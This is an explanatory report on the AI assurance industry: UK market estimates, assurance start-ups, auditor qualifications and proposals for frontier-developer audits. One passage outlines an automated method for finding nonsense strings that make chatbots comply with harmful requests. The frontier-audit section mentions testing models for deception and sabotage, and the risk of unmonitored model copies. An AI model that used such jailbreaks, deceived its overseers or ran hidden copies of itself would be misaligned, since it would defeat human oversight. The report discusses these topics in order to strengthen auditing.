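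In *What boards should demand from AI*, written for company directors, Erika Legara, a data scientist at the Asian Institute of Management, accepts that auditors' skills in AI are uneven and that the methods are still developing, but points out that financial auditing took decades to become credible. She advises organisations that aren't ready for formal assurance to start with regular, structured assessments of their important systems, because these build the records and habits that a later audit will need.

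This is a good argument for doing the work that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but a weaker one for getting the certificate, because the benefits Legara describes come from the assessments and would be the same without it. The certificate adds a signal to outsiders, who may well draw the wrong conclusion from it, as ServiceNow's announcement shows. If customers ask only for the certificate, a company with a limited budget could also reasonably choose it over a thorough test of its riskiest product.

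Certifiers could narrow this gap without waiting for better research. The auditors of the refund agent's maker already sample its test records. They could also pick one version and watch the maker's staff rerun the test, as BABL AI's auditors do with bias calculations. They could then check whether 300 conversations are enough to support the failure rate the maker quotes to customers. The certificate would still not guarantee how the agent behaves, but buyers would know that an independent person had seen at least one result reproduced.

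## Assurance firms: who they are and what they took from universities

Certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 sell AI assurance, as do start-ups, software companies, consultancies and AI developers. A few of the start-ups grew out of university research. The most detailed figures on this market come from the UK, but they are older than they look, and many of the firms included also build AI.

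### What the UK figures count

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and adding £1.01 billion of value to the economy. The consultancy Frontier Economics produced the estimate under a £159,725 contract that ran from late November 2023 to March 2024 (Contracts Finder, 2023). ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, so the figures describe the market before certification against that standard was under way.

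The £1.01 billion is gross value added (GVA), roughly what the firms earn from sales minus what they spend on other companies' goods and services. Their revenue is therefore higher, although ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) gives the £1.01 billion as revenue. In cyber security, an older but similar industry, UK firms have revenue of £14.7 billion and GVA of £9.1 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity sector revenue reaches £14.7 billion in UK*. At the same ratio, AI assurance revenue would be about £1.6 billion.

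Only 84 of the 524 firms are specialists. The largest group is the 225 AI developers. Another 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance alongside other services, and 33 are companies that assure the AI they use themselves. So at most 266 firms neither develop AI nor mainly check their own. DSIT says developers are the largest group because they have the best access to information about AI models. Members of the public in its focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer seeking a profit.

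The specialists account for £0.36 billion of the GVA, an average of £4.3 million each. Most of them are very small, so a few larger ones probably produce much of the total. The workforce figures are harder to believe, because specialists and developers employ 96 per cent of the staff, which leaves about 500 people for the other 215 firms, or just over two each. Perhaps the big professional firms had barely entered the market by early 2024, or perhaps the estimate missed staff who were already checking AI under another name, such as risk management, the term that financial companies told DSIT they preferred.

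Official figures for the number of firms are also inconsistent. DSIT's 2025 roadmap refers to "over 524 companies" in one place and to 161 UK-based firms in another, and attributes the 161 to the same 2024 analysis. No combination of the four groups adds up to 161. Most likely, 161 firms have their headquarters in the UK and the other 363 are foreign companies that do business there, but DSIT does not explain the difference.

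DSIT also compares the 84 specialists with the 17 counted in the UK government's 2023 *Artificial Intelligence sector study* and concludes that their number has grown significantly. Part of the increase may come from a different way of counting, because other contractors, including Perspective Economics and Ipsos, carried out the 2023 study.

Newer figures are hard to find. *One year on* (2026), the trade association techUK's programme for a September 2026 conference, still uses the 2024 estimate. There is little to compare it with outside the UK. DSIT says the British market is larger, relative to the economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France, but its main report does not give the size of those markets.

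### The projections for 2035

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* forecasts that the market's GVA will rise from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £6.53 billion by 2035, which implies growth of about 18.5 per cent a year. The forecast assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the present barriers remain.

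Ten months later, DSIT's roadmap raised the figure to "over £18.8 billion" if the UK removes the barriers to AI adoption. Reaching that would take growth of about 30 per cent a year for 11 years, and the roadmap does not show the calculation. A ministerial statement on the same day (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025) put the market's potential value at "as much as" £18.8 billion, which makes the figure a maximum rather than a minimum.

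For comparison, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the GVA of the whole UK AI sector at £11.8 billion in 2024. Assurance would have to grow to more than one and a half times that size. That is conceivable, because the AI sector's GVA had doubled in a year. But cyber security, the model that British officials most often cite, has grown more slowly. The UK government put its contribution at nearly £4 billion in 2019, and it has grown by roughly 12 to 15 per cent a year since. At that rate, AI assurance would reach between £3.5 billion and £4.7 billion by 2035.

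Both projections also depend on how much AI British companies buy. DSIT supports its optimism with a forecast that the UK's AI market will exceed $1 trillion by 2035, more than five times its $184 billion figure for the whole world in 2024. The £18.8 billion projection is better read as an ambition, whereas the £6.53 billion is an extrapolation with a clear assumption that readers can dispute.

### Types of provider

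DSIT divides what these firms sell into two kinds: advice, training and procedures that help a company plan its own assurance, and technical tools that test AI systems. Larger providers tend to audit a system's whole life and write recommendations for the client, while smaller ones more often examine governance at a distance.

Some firms bring expertise from outside AI. HaystackID (2026), a Chicago company that manages evidence for lawsuits and investigations, began selling AI governance services in February 2026. The services include listing a client's AI systems, fairness tests and compliance audits, and the company's main selling point is that its evidence will stand up in court. Other firms sell software for a company's own staff to use. The London start-up AI Score has a platform that tracks how a business uses AI and puts controls on its AI agents. Its founders raised $5.4 million in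 September 2026, according to Tech.eu's *UK startup AI Score raises $5.4M to scale its enterprise AI governance* (2026).

| Type | Example | Main product | Probable place in DSIT's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist start-ups | Holistic AI, from University College London | Audits, and software for overseeing AI | Specialised firms |
| Accountancy, testing and consulting firms | PwC, BSI, HaystackID | Certificates, tests and advice | Diversified firms |
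| Software platforms | AI Score | Records of, and controls on, a company's use of AI | No separate group |
| Non-profit evaluators | METR | Tests of advanced models | Left out |
| Insurers | AIUC | Insurance tied to tests and a certificate | No separate group |
| In-house teams | A developer's own testers | Checks on the company's own systems | AI developers and in-house adopters |

DSIT's market study, the best available, leaves out universities and non-profits because they do not provide commercial services. That makes sense for an economic estimate, but it means the study does not show how much academics contribute.

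### Holistic AI

Emre Kazim, a philosopher, joined the computer science department at University College London (UCL) in 2018, when engineers there were asking how to show the public that an algorithm deserved trust. Adriano Koshiyama, a doctoral student in the department, was working out how to test algorithms technically. Kazim told the story in *5 Q's for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI*, an interview with the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank (Behrens, 2022). He and Koshiyama wanted to assess algorithms properly and explain the results to non-engineers. CDEI described both problems in 2021.

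Koshiyama and several co-authors wrote a framework called "Towards Algorithm Auditing". The team tried it in practice and then set up a company, Holistic AI, which AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) dates to 2020. In an August 2021 article listed on the OECD's page *Emre Kazim*, the founders and Philip Treleaven of UCL still described their work as a first step towards defining what an algorithm audit contains, so they had started the company before they considered the method finished.

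As Kazim described the process in 2022, auditors first established where the client used the system, who used it and who was responsible for it. They then chose which of four risks to test: bias, explainability (whether anyone can find out why the system gave a particular result), robustness and privacy. Recruitment software needed a test for bias, but Kazim saw no point in testing a trading algorithm for it and would concentrate on robustness and performance instead. The auditors also looked at the client's documents, internal reporting and controls. If they found a fault, they proposed a remedy, and once the client had applied it, they declared the system assured. Under the accountants' rules, advice of that kind would count as consulting.

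The founders stopped using some academic terms in order to sell their services. Kazim dropped the phrase "AI ethics" because people disagree about what is ethical, and chose "auditing" because companies already knew what it was. He conceded that the comparison with financial auditing was limited and that the work was closer to a medical diagnosis.

The company has since changed a good deal. Holistic AI's *Our Foundation* describes a governance platform that continuously monitors a client's AI, and AI Magazine places the company's headquarters in California. The magazine lists seven services, with audits last. The others include an inventory of the client's AI systems and a search for "shadow AI", which employees use without their employer's knowledge. Holistic AI names eBay, Unilever and GSK among its customers.

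Software can monitor hundreds of systems for far less than auditing each one, which is presumably why large companies buy it. But the early method relied on a person judging which risks mattered for a particular system in a particular business, and software does that part least well. The company says it turns research into product features but doesn't identify which features came from UCL, so an outsider can't tell how much of the original framework the product still uses.

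Holistic AI continued its research after the spin-out. Its *Emre Kazim* credits Kazim with more than 50 peer-reviewed articles. Koshiyama co-wrote the 2023 paper that criticised New York City's methods for scored hiring tools. The city's law created demand for the kind of audits Holistic AI sold, so the authors may have had a commercial motive, but readers can check their argument with a few made-up applicants.

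### Other routes from research to firms

Gray Swan took a technique for attacking chatbots from its founders' work at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 they showed that a program could find strings of apparent nonsense that, when added to a harmful request, made a chatbot comply. The program searched for the strings on models that anyone could download and inspect, but many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose inner workings the researchers could not see. This work is useful to clients, who want to know whether their own products are vulnerable to such attacks. The company's public competitions have since given it many new attacks.

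LatticeFlow AI came out of ETH Zurich, a Swiss university whose researchers have worked on testing neural networks and proving that they behave reliably. In 2024 the company and researchers from ETH and INSAIT, an institute in Sofia, released COMPL-AI, free software that matches the broad requirements of the EU AI Act to existing benchmarks and scores language models on them. This gives compliance officers something to measure, but the scores are only as good as the benchmarks.

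In January 2026 LatticeFlow AI bought AI Sonar, a Dublin business whose software finds AI systems inside a company. Petar Tsankov, LatticeFlow AI's chief executive, said at the time that AI governance was a technical discipline that companies could not manage with "paper checklists or dashboards". Even so, LatticeFlow AI now sells a way of finding AI as well as testing it, as Holistic AI does, since customers probably can't commission tests of systems they don't know they have. Both companies began with methods for testing AI, and their software for finding it owes little to either founding team's research.

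Some spin-outs start from a neighbouring field. Students and academics in the information security department at Royal Holloway, University of London, founded Seclea in 2021, with help from two public programmes that turn research into businesses. Royal Holloway (2021) described Seclea's product as a platform for putting a responsible AI framework into practice. BABL AI has academics on its staff but took the core of its procedure from financial auditing. Other specialist firms did not start in universities. David Sully co-founded the London red-teaming company Advai in 2020 after working on defence and security for the UK government for more than a decade.

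People also carry methods with them when they change jobs. According to techUK's speaker biographies, a manager at Holistic AI previously tested AI models for financial clients at PwC and credits that work as the foundation for what they now develop. Here the knowledge moved from an accountancy firm to a university spin-out, the opposite of the direction policymakers usually imagine.

Free software probably spreads academic methods furthest. Any tester can download toolkits such as Ragas and the government's Inspect without paying or telling anyone, so nobody can count how many paid assessments depend on them. Paid advice from academics to assurance firms is even harder to trace, because private companies seldom publish their contracts.

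No study found so far measures the share of assurance practice that comes from universities. Company histories can't settle the question, since firms gain by advertising academic founders but have little reason to mention the free academic tools they use. Researchers could roughly estimate the share by tracing each measure and procedure in a sample of assessment reports to its source. Most of those reports are confidential, so the assurance firms would have to cooperate.

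### What buyers pay for

Most buyers want to protect their reputation, according to DSIT, and may not appreciate what else assurance could do for them. The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, lists more potential benefits in *Assuring growth* (2024), including fewer breakdowns, lower insurance costs and fewer lawsuits. Specialist firms find many of their customers in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where companies already pay people to check for risks.

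DSIT's research found that buyers know least about the methods closest to AI research. In industry, 98 per cent were familiar with risk assessments and 94 per cent with performance testing, but only 62 per cent knew of bias audits, 37 per cent of model cards (short documents stating what a model is for and how well it performs) and 35 per cent of red-teaming. These figures are at least two years old, and red-teaming has probably become better known since, but they still help to explain why a firm with academic roots might lead with risk management in its marketing.

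Regulation creates demand for assurance even among companies it does not cover. DSIT cites research by a group of UK regulators, which found that British customers buying assurance increasingly looked to the EU AI Act and New York's bias audit law. In October 2026 the data-management company Collibra bought trail ML, a Munich start-up, to automate compliance with the EU Act (Stan, 2026, *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance*). Such demand can weaken quickly when politicians change a deadline. HaystackID launched its services with a warning about the Act's timetable, and five months later the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

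techUK, which represents technology companies, some of which sell assurance, says that investors ask for evidence of assurance before they invest and that procurement teams increasingly write AI governance into contracts. It gives no figures for either trend. The UK government has considered using its own purchasing power in the same way, starting with a free self-assessment tool. Suppliers would complete the assessment themselves, so it might spread good habits without bringing assurance firms much business.

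Defence buyers have stronger reasons to pay for thorough assurance, because mistakes in critical missions can have serious consequences. But *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) finds that several factors hold back both supply and demand.

These motives favour research whose results are easy to report. The impact ratio spread easily because it produces one number that a regulator has asked for. Two University of Washington methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. They became popular partly because they give a simple answer to customers who want an "explanation". DSIT reports that more than 38 per cent of the AI governance tools assessed by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit, mentioned, recommended or included problematic measures. The measures the Forum objected to included LIME and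 SHAP, as well as the four-fifths rule when people apply it outside American employment law. Academic methods can therefore do harm in practice if people use them without heeding the researchers' warnings.

Insurers have the best commercial reason to pay for careful measurement. Suppose one covers the retailer's refund agent, which handles 50,000 requests a month, and each forbidden refund costs £40. Losses would be £2,000 a month at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and £20,000 at 1 per cent. If the agent passed 300 tests without a failure, either rate would still be plausible. About 3,000 tests without a failure would rule out a rate much above 0.1 per cent. A procurement team that only needs to know whether an outside firm has tested the agent would accept 300 tests, but an insurer that did the same could set its premium at a tenth of what it needs.

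## Training and qualifications for assurance practitioners

People can sell most kinds of AI assurance without any qualification. New York City requires its bias auditors to be independent but does not require them to have any qualifications. Accredited certifiers of AI management systems must use auditors with set amounts of experience and training, but they are only one part of the market. Working out whether a claim needs 300 tests or 3,000 takes only basic statistics, but in Singapore's pilot the co-founder of a testing firm got this kind of calculation wrong.

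### What a practitioner has to know

The UK government and the Alan Turing Institute have studied the skills AI auditors need, as an example of the wider assurance field. According to DSIT, they found that every auditor needs to understand risks and how to reduce them, law and ethics, and the client's sector. Auditors also have to judge both a system's technical compliance and its effects on society. Governance auditors, who examine how an organisation manages its AI, need more skill in leadership and strategy, while technical assessors need a deeper understanding of complex models.

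Assurance firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and teach little that auditors can use. On-the-job training is common in AI work generally, and 88 per cent of organisations in a UK government survey of the AI labour market used it. The drawback in assurance is that new auditors learn their employer's method, including any mistakes in it, and may never see another. DSIT's summary does not say how many people the researchers consulted or how they chose them, so it is hard to tell how typical these findings are.

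Groves and colleagues are more open about how they did their interview study. Between November 2024 and February 2025, they interviewed 15 people from audit firms, organisations that test models, standards bodies, and providers of training or certificates. The interviewees named three essential areas of knowledge: technical skill, particularly in statistics and data science; law and policy, including how to turn a legal requirement into a technical specification; and corporate risk management. They doubted that one person could know all three in depth and preferred a team of specialists.

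On the triage tool, for example, a statistician would calculate the miss rate, a lawyer would explain what equality law requires and an emergency doctor would decide who counts as critically ill. They would also have to understand one another, since the statistician's result depends on the doctor's definition. Small firms may not be able to afford such a team. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors who lack some of the expertise should state how this limits their conclusions. A two-person firm could then take the hospital's job if it told the board that no doctor had checked the definition of critically ill.

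The interviewees agreed less about how these skills apply to particular systems. Chatbot testers have to design and vary prompts, which auditors of conventional hiring tools seldom need to do. One interviewee described the methods for evaluating autonomous agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

The Turing research suggests a common core of training for every auditor, including knowledge of social effects, while the interview study suggests separate certificates for specialists who work together. SFIA, a skills framework that employers use to describe technology jobs, is closer to the interviewees' view because it treats AI assurance as responsibilities spread across engineering, operations, governance and independent oversight.

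The right mix of technical specialists and generalists also depends on the task. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) compared audits in several industries and found that technical specialists make up more than 70 per cent of audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products itself. Public bodies that only oversee private auditors can rely more on generalists.

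### Certificates, courses and degrees

| Type | Example | Who sets the syllabus | What candidates do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional association's certificate | Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) | IAPP, an association for privacy professionals | Multiple-choice exam on AI, the law, and governing how organisations develop and use AI |
| Extra certificate for qualified auditors | Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) | ISACA, an association for IT auditors | Multiple-choice exam on AI governance, operations and audit techniques |
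| Certificate in one standard | ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | Training companies, working from the standard | Short course and exam |
| Assurance provider's own programme | BABL AI, ForHumanity | The provider | Training in the provider's approach to audits |
| University degree | York's master's in safety-critical systems | The university | Coursework, exams and a project |

The AIGP mainly suits people who manage AI inside an organisation. Candidates have to know what a bias test is for, but a multiple-choice exam can't show whether they could run one. ISACA's certificate is for auditors and admits only people who already hold a recognised audit qualification, such as ISACA's own Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA). It therefore excludes a computer scientist who designs bias tests but has never qualified as an auditor.

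*Where will AI assurance skills come from*, published by the accountancy body ICAEW about a panel at its first AI assurance conference in May 2025, covers the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for individuals. A buyer could easily confuse these with a company's certificate for the same standard. A lead auditor's certificate alone does not entitle the holder to lead an accredited audit, which also requires experience.

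Assurance providers' own programmes are probably closest to the work, since BABL AI, for example, also carries out audits. But the same organisation writes the method, teaches it and examines the candidates, so a pass shows only that the candidate learned its approach. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors also offers training and has a code of conduct.

DSIT reported in September 2025 that the quality of existing certificates was difficult to judge, and that no organisation accredited by UKAS issued any of them. ISACA's CISA certificate has American accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024, an international standard for bodies that certify people. But accreditation covers named certificates, so ISACA's newer AI certificate does not gain it automatically. *What does Credible AI Competence Actually look like*, an opinion piece on AI skills in general in the trade publication FE News,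 argues that employers can't compare certificates when every provider defines competence differently. It recommends using regulated awarding bodies, which already certify competence in other subjects.

Universities have stronger checks on their degrees. External examiners from other universities review the marking, and BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, accredits many British computing degrees. But that accreditation covers computing, so it doesn't show that graduates can audit an AI system. York, where AMLAS originated, trains doctoral students in the safety of AI. Its graduates should understand assurance cases well, but they are too few to staff an industry with more than 500 firms.

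Groves and colleagues suggest that universities add specialist modules to existing degrees, such as one on testing whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. Apprenticeships may be a quicker route. The Turing research found that England's occupational standards, the official job descriptions on which employers and colleges base apprenticeships, already include the skills that AI auditors need, but the standards do not mention AI assurance or explain how to combine those skills. Universities teach degree apprenticeships to these standards, so a revised standard could bring assurance into their courses without a new degree.

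*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes extra courses for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, who already have many of the technical skills and could earn money and gain experience from audit work. They would probably need most help with skills that research doesn't teach, such as judging a client's documents and staying independent when that client pays them.

Public bodies are trying to share skills instead of buying them. *Building trust in AI*, by CIPFA, the professional body for public finance, advises internal auditors to form networks, because detecting bias and analysing suppliers' contracts are often too specialised for one team. The DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, runs an AI Audit Skill Share Group where the regulators' technical experts learn from one another.

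### People, processes or firms

An assurance firm could try to convince a hospital that it can test triage software in three ways. Its statistician could hold a personal certificate, an outside body could certify the firm's procedure for measuring miss rates, or UKAS could accredit the firm. DSIT considered all three options in its 2025 roadmap and chose to start with certifying individuals.

DSIT objected to certifying processes partly because the technical standards are new, so a certificate might imply a consensus that doesn't exist. A firm with a certified method would also find it harder to change that method as knowledge improved, and firms combine methods differently for each client. Certification can be slow too. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, it takes six months to a year on average, and many companies don't take part because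 of the cost.

A similar shortage of standards makes it difficult to accredit assurance firms. Their services vary so much that DSIT thought it would be hard to write one set of requirements for all of them. Certifying a firm's management system seemed more feasible, but it doesn't guarantee that the firm's audits are good.

Certifying people requires less agreement about methods than certifying processes does. A code of ethics doesn't depend on agreement about how to measure bias, and a qualified person, unlike a certified procedure, can adapt to a new method. DSIT's objection to certifying processes still applies to part of any exam, because an examiner can't fairly mark an answer wrong if experts disagree about which fairness measure suits a triage tool.

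Certification also does not make auditors commercially independent. Better-trained auditors in New York would still have depended on vendors for data and on clients for work. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) puts independence alongside competence for this reason, and treats acting as both auditor and consultant as a serious conflict of interest.

DSIT's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which began work in 2021. The Council publishes a standard of competence and commitment for the whole profession and divides the field into specialisms. Other bodies assess candidates under licence, and the Council awards professional titles up to chartered status. This structure would suit AI assurance because it combines the common core the Turing research implies with the specialist tracks the interviewees wanted.

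But cyber security already had a great deal for the Council to organise. Its best-known personal certificate, the CISSP, dates from 1994, so employers had almost three decades of experience with such exams before the Council existed. The IAPP launched its AI governance certificate, the AIGP, only in 2024. An AI assurance body would have to create much of what the Cyber Security Council could adopt from others.

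### The BCS consortium

In June 2026 DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium and put BCS in charge for an initial year. The consortium's chair is the technologist Emma McGuigan, and its vice-chair is Sharron Gunn, the chief executive of BCS. The other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. The two independent experts are Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, an international group on AI quality, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton. techUK runs a separate advisory group for industry.

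BCS lists five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year.

| Workstream | First-year deliverable |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of the skills that assurance professionals need |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code, and a process for registering people who follow it |
| Information access | Requirements for the information that assessors need from clients |
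| Data standards and international interoperability | Recommendations on data standards, and on making the UK framework compatible with those abroad |
| Building the profession | Recommendations on wider adoption and growth, with a paper on the profession's future |

The third workstream could matter most to the quality of audits, since it deals with the missing data that undermined New York's audits. Certificates come later, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* names AI auditing as their likely starting point, as DSIT's roadmap did.

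Halfway through the year, none of the five deliverables appears to be public. In September a BCS representative was still talking about helping to build the foundations of the profession, and on 1 December techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* said only that the consortium was "driving work on the profession". The deadline is about June 2027, so the lack of published deliverables is not a sign of failure.

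Hall is the only founding member named as a university academic. The Alan Turing Institute, whose research informed the plan, is not a founding member, though it could be among the observers, whom BCS does not name. Research can also contribute through NPL, a measurement laboratory, and through the Ada Lovelace Institute, which Lara Groves, who led the interview study, expects to help drive the workstreams. Still, a skills framework partly determines what universities will have to teach, and one academic is little representation for them.

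BCS also has an interest in the result. It recommends that AI practitioners be required to hold professional registration, "ideally Chartered", and it awards chartered status itself. BCS reports in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* that its recommendations feature throughout DSIT's plan. A professional body is a natural choice to design a profession because it knows how to run a register. But the consortium also has to decide whether AI assurance needs a register at all, and BCS had already made up its mind on that.

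### The argument over early rules

Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, argued for professionalising AI at a conference in September 2026. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* that Logan compared AI with medicine and law, where society learned "sometimes painfully" what happens when nobody tests expertise. Four in five BCS members who answered a survey wanted recognised ethical training or certification. People who join a professional body are more likely than others to want certification, so the survey is weak evidence of demand in the wider industry.

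Better evidence comes from factory inspections. For *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers and found that less trained and less experienced teams reported fewer violations, so training probably helps auditors find faults. Teams also reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, which suggests that well-trained auditors would still need rules about who pays them.

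The main worry is that an early qualification would teach methods that don't work. Davis and colleagues reviewed research on auditing whole AI systems and found that over 66 per cent of the audits were concepts or proposals and fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification. Outside auditors in aviation have to complete training in AS9100, the industry's quality standard, but the industry had to agree on the standard before anyone could teach it.

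Groves and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether imperfect standards help. Some thought such standards create momentum, and saw New York's law as a step towards making assurance normal. Others feared that poor standards would make assurance merely symbolic and damage the profession's credibility. A general certificate could also do harm, because its holder might wrongly feel qualified to approve a system in banking or medicine.

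Rules could also keep people out. An exam that requires practical experience is more informative but harder for beginners to enter, and an easy exam gives employers little information. Experienced practitioners may not bother with either, and Groves and colleagues warn that the certificate could then become a sign that its holder lacks experience. But the present system isn't very open. The Turing research found no clear and accessible route into AI auditing, and firms that train in-house choose whom to train.

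Most proposals try to avoid these problems by being flexible. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks, for example in technical testing, risk management and law, with further certificates later in a career. A workshop that techUK (2025) held with DSIT and the Ada Lovelace Institute discussed how to recognise experience as well as formal study. A techUK paper proposes several routes to certification, with clear boundaries between ethical, audit and compliance work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes starting with basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and raising the requirements over time. Groves and colleagues also point to toxicologists, who have to recertify every five years. Five years seems too long for AI because its uses change quickly. Even three years ago, few companies let an AI agent issue refunds.

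The case for early rules is strongest for the parts of the job that are unlikely to change. An auditor will still need to know how many tests are needed to support a claim, what counts as good evidence and when to refuse a client. A qualification could cover these now, while short courses that expire quickly could cover which fairness measure or jailbreak test to use. Examiners could also plant faults and count how many each candidate finds, as a trial of assurance firms could. That would test ability directly without requiring every candidate to use the same method, and a self-taught tester could pass as easily as someone with a degree.

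A voluntary register has limited power even if the exam is good. An auditor struck off for hiding a bad result could keep selling audits to anyone who didn't check. Two of the interviewees wanted regulators to enforce professional standards for this reason. Government departments could give the register some force by hiring only from it, but if they did so too soon, they would turn away competent researchers and small firms that hadn't yet had time to register.

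## External audits of frontier AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These audits are harder than checks on a hiring tool or a refund agent because much of what the auditor needs to see is secret. In September California adopted a law requiring auditors who check whether AI companies comply with state rules to join a professional register, which gives the register more force than voluntary membership would.

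### The proposal for frontier audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, gives the fullest account of what such an audit should contain. Miles Brundage, who previously worked on policy at OpenAI, led the work at AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for audits of AI companies. His 47 co-authors include researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and MIT. Others work for METR and Apollo Research, which test models for developers, or for UL Solutions and AIUC, which sell tests and certificates. All four organisations could gain work if governments adopted the paper's proposal.

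Under the proposal, outside experts would check a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards, using information the public can't see. The proposal covers developers whose models are at most a year behind the best and aren't released for anyone to copy. The paper sets out eight design principles and compares them with what outside assessors were doing in December 2025.

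| Principle | What it would require | Usual practice in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of risks | Cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots | Tests of what models can do and, increasingly, of tendencies such as deception |
| Organisational perspective | Examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally | Tests of models; few checks on governance or safety culture |
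| Levels of assurance | State how much confidence the audit can give | No shared scale |
| Access | Let auditors see confidential material under secure conditions | The same access as ordinary users |
| Continuous monitoring | Withdraw findings when the facts behind them change | One-off assessments |
| Independent experts | Disclose financial ties and stop companies shopping for lenient auditors | Evaluators who depend on companies' goodwill and sometimes their money |
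| Rigour | Follow a standard process, with the auditor free to choose the measures | Methods and effort that vary widely |
| Clarity | Publish reports in a standard form, and give boards the full version | Sparse accounts that sometimes don't name the evaluator |

An audit of the whole company can catch risks that a test of its products would miss. For example, a developer might sell a well-tested chatbot while its engineers use a stronger, unreleased model that could leak out or damage the company's own systems.

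The paper also departs from the approach of BABL AI, whose auditors review tests that the client has run. Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to define their own measures rather than validate the company's choices. This costs more, but the case for it is stronger in frontier AI than in hiring, because a frontier developer knows far more than its auditor about where its tests are weak.

### Four levels of assurance

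The public often believes that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less. The paper's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to prevent the same misunderstanding by making clear how much an auditor took on trust. Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its newest unreleased model does inside the company. An auditor might treat the claim roughly as follows at each level.

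| Level | Access | Evidence | Conclusion | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The model, and some confidential information that the company provides | Tests of the model and the company's account of its monitoring | The claim is consistent with what the company showed, for this system | Yes, the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, including staff and governance records | Interviews, past alerts, and rules on who may use the model | The company's arrangements as a whole support the claim | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
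| AAL-3 | Most of the relevant systems and processes | The auditor's own comparison of monitoring logs with records of computer use | The claim holds after a search for subtle errors | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to uncover what the company might hide | Independent proof that no unmonitored copy is running | The company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | No |

The level rates the audit, not the company's safety, so an AAL-2 audit can find that a developer is careless while an AAL-1 audit gives a good developer a clean report. Readers could easily mistake the level for a safety rating, particularly because Anthropic uses the similar term "AI Safety Levels" for the protections on its models.

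*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that all frontier developers start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced move to AAL-2 soon. At either level, an auditor could miss deliberate deception by the company. The higher levels would address this, but they aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors have no proven way to establish everything a developer runs on its chips without seeing its most valuable secrets. The paper recommends that governments, philanthropists and the developers themselves pay for research and early pilots.

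### What outsiders have been allowed to examine

Ordinary users have what testers call "black-box" access, meaning they can send a model prompts and read its answers but cannot see how it works. By the end of 2025, a few developers had let government institutes see more, including models' written reasoning and the companies' internal documents. Hardly any outsiders had "white-box" access, which lets a tester examine a model's internal calculations.

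According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found problems that developers fixed before releasing their models. This is good evidence that outsiders notice problems that staff miss. It is weaker evidence about commercial auditors, because the two institutes don't rely on developers for their income.

The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. It also mentions an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and an assessment by OpenAI and Anthropic of each other's systems. Competitors have the skills to assess each other, but each knows that the other will publish results about its models.

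Developers usually negotiate access through a separate confidential contract with each evaluator, and they can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Readers therefore can't tell whether the published assessments are typical or only the favourable ones, as with the bias audits that New York employers never posted. Evaluators also often lose access after the first assessment, so a later version of the model may reach the public without outside review.

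Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Developers don't want to hand over models that were expensive to train, or governments their test questions about biological weapons. Secure enclaves could solve both problems. An enclave is an isolated area of a computer's hardware that keeps data encrypted while a program works on it, so that even the machine's owner can't read the data. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the questions, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, has piloted this approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

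An enclave suits a test that the auditor and the company have agreed in advance, but it would be of little use to an auditor who wanted to ask an engineer why the company ignored a warning. For that kind of material, the paper suggests letting a few members of the audit team read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also suggests having an AI system summarise documents too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, which would be harder to do if the company's own model wrote it.

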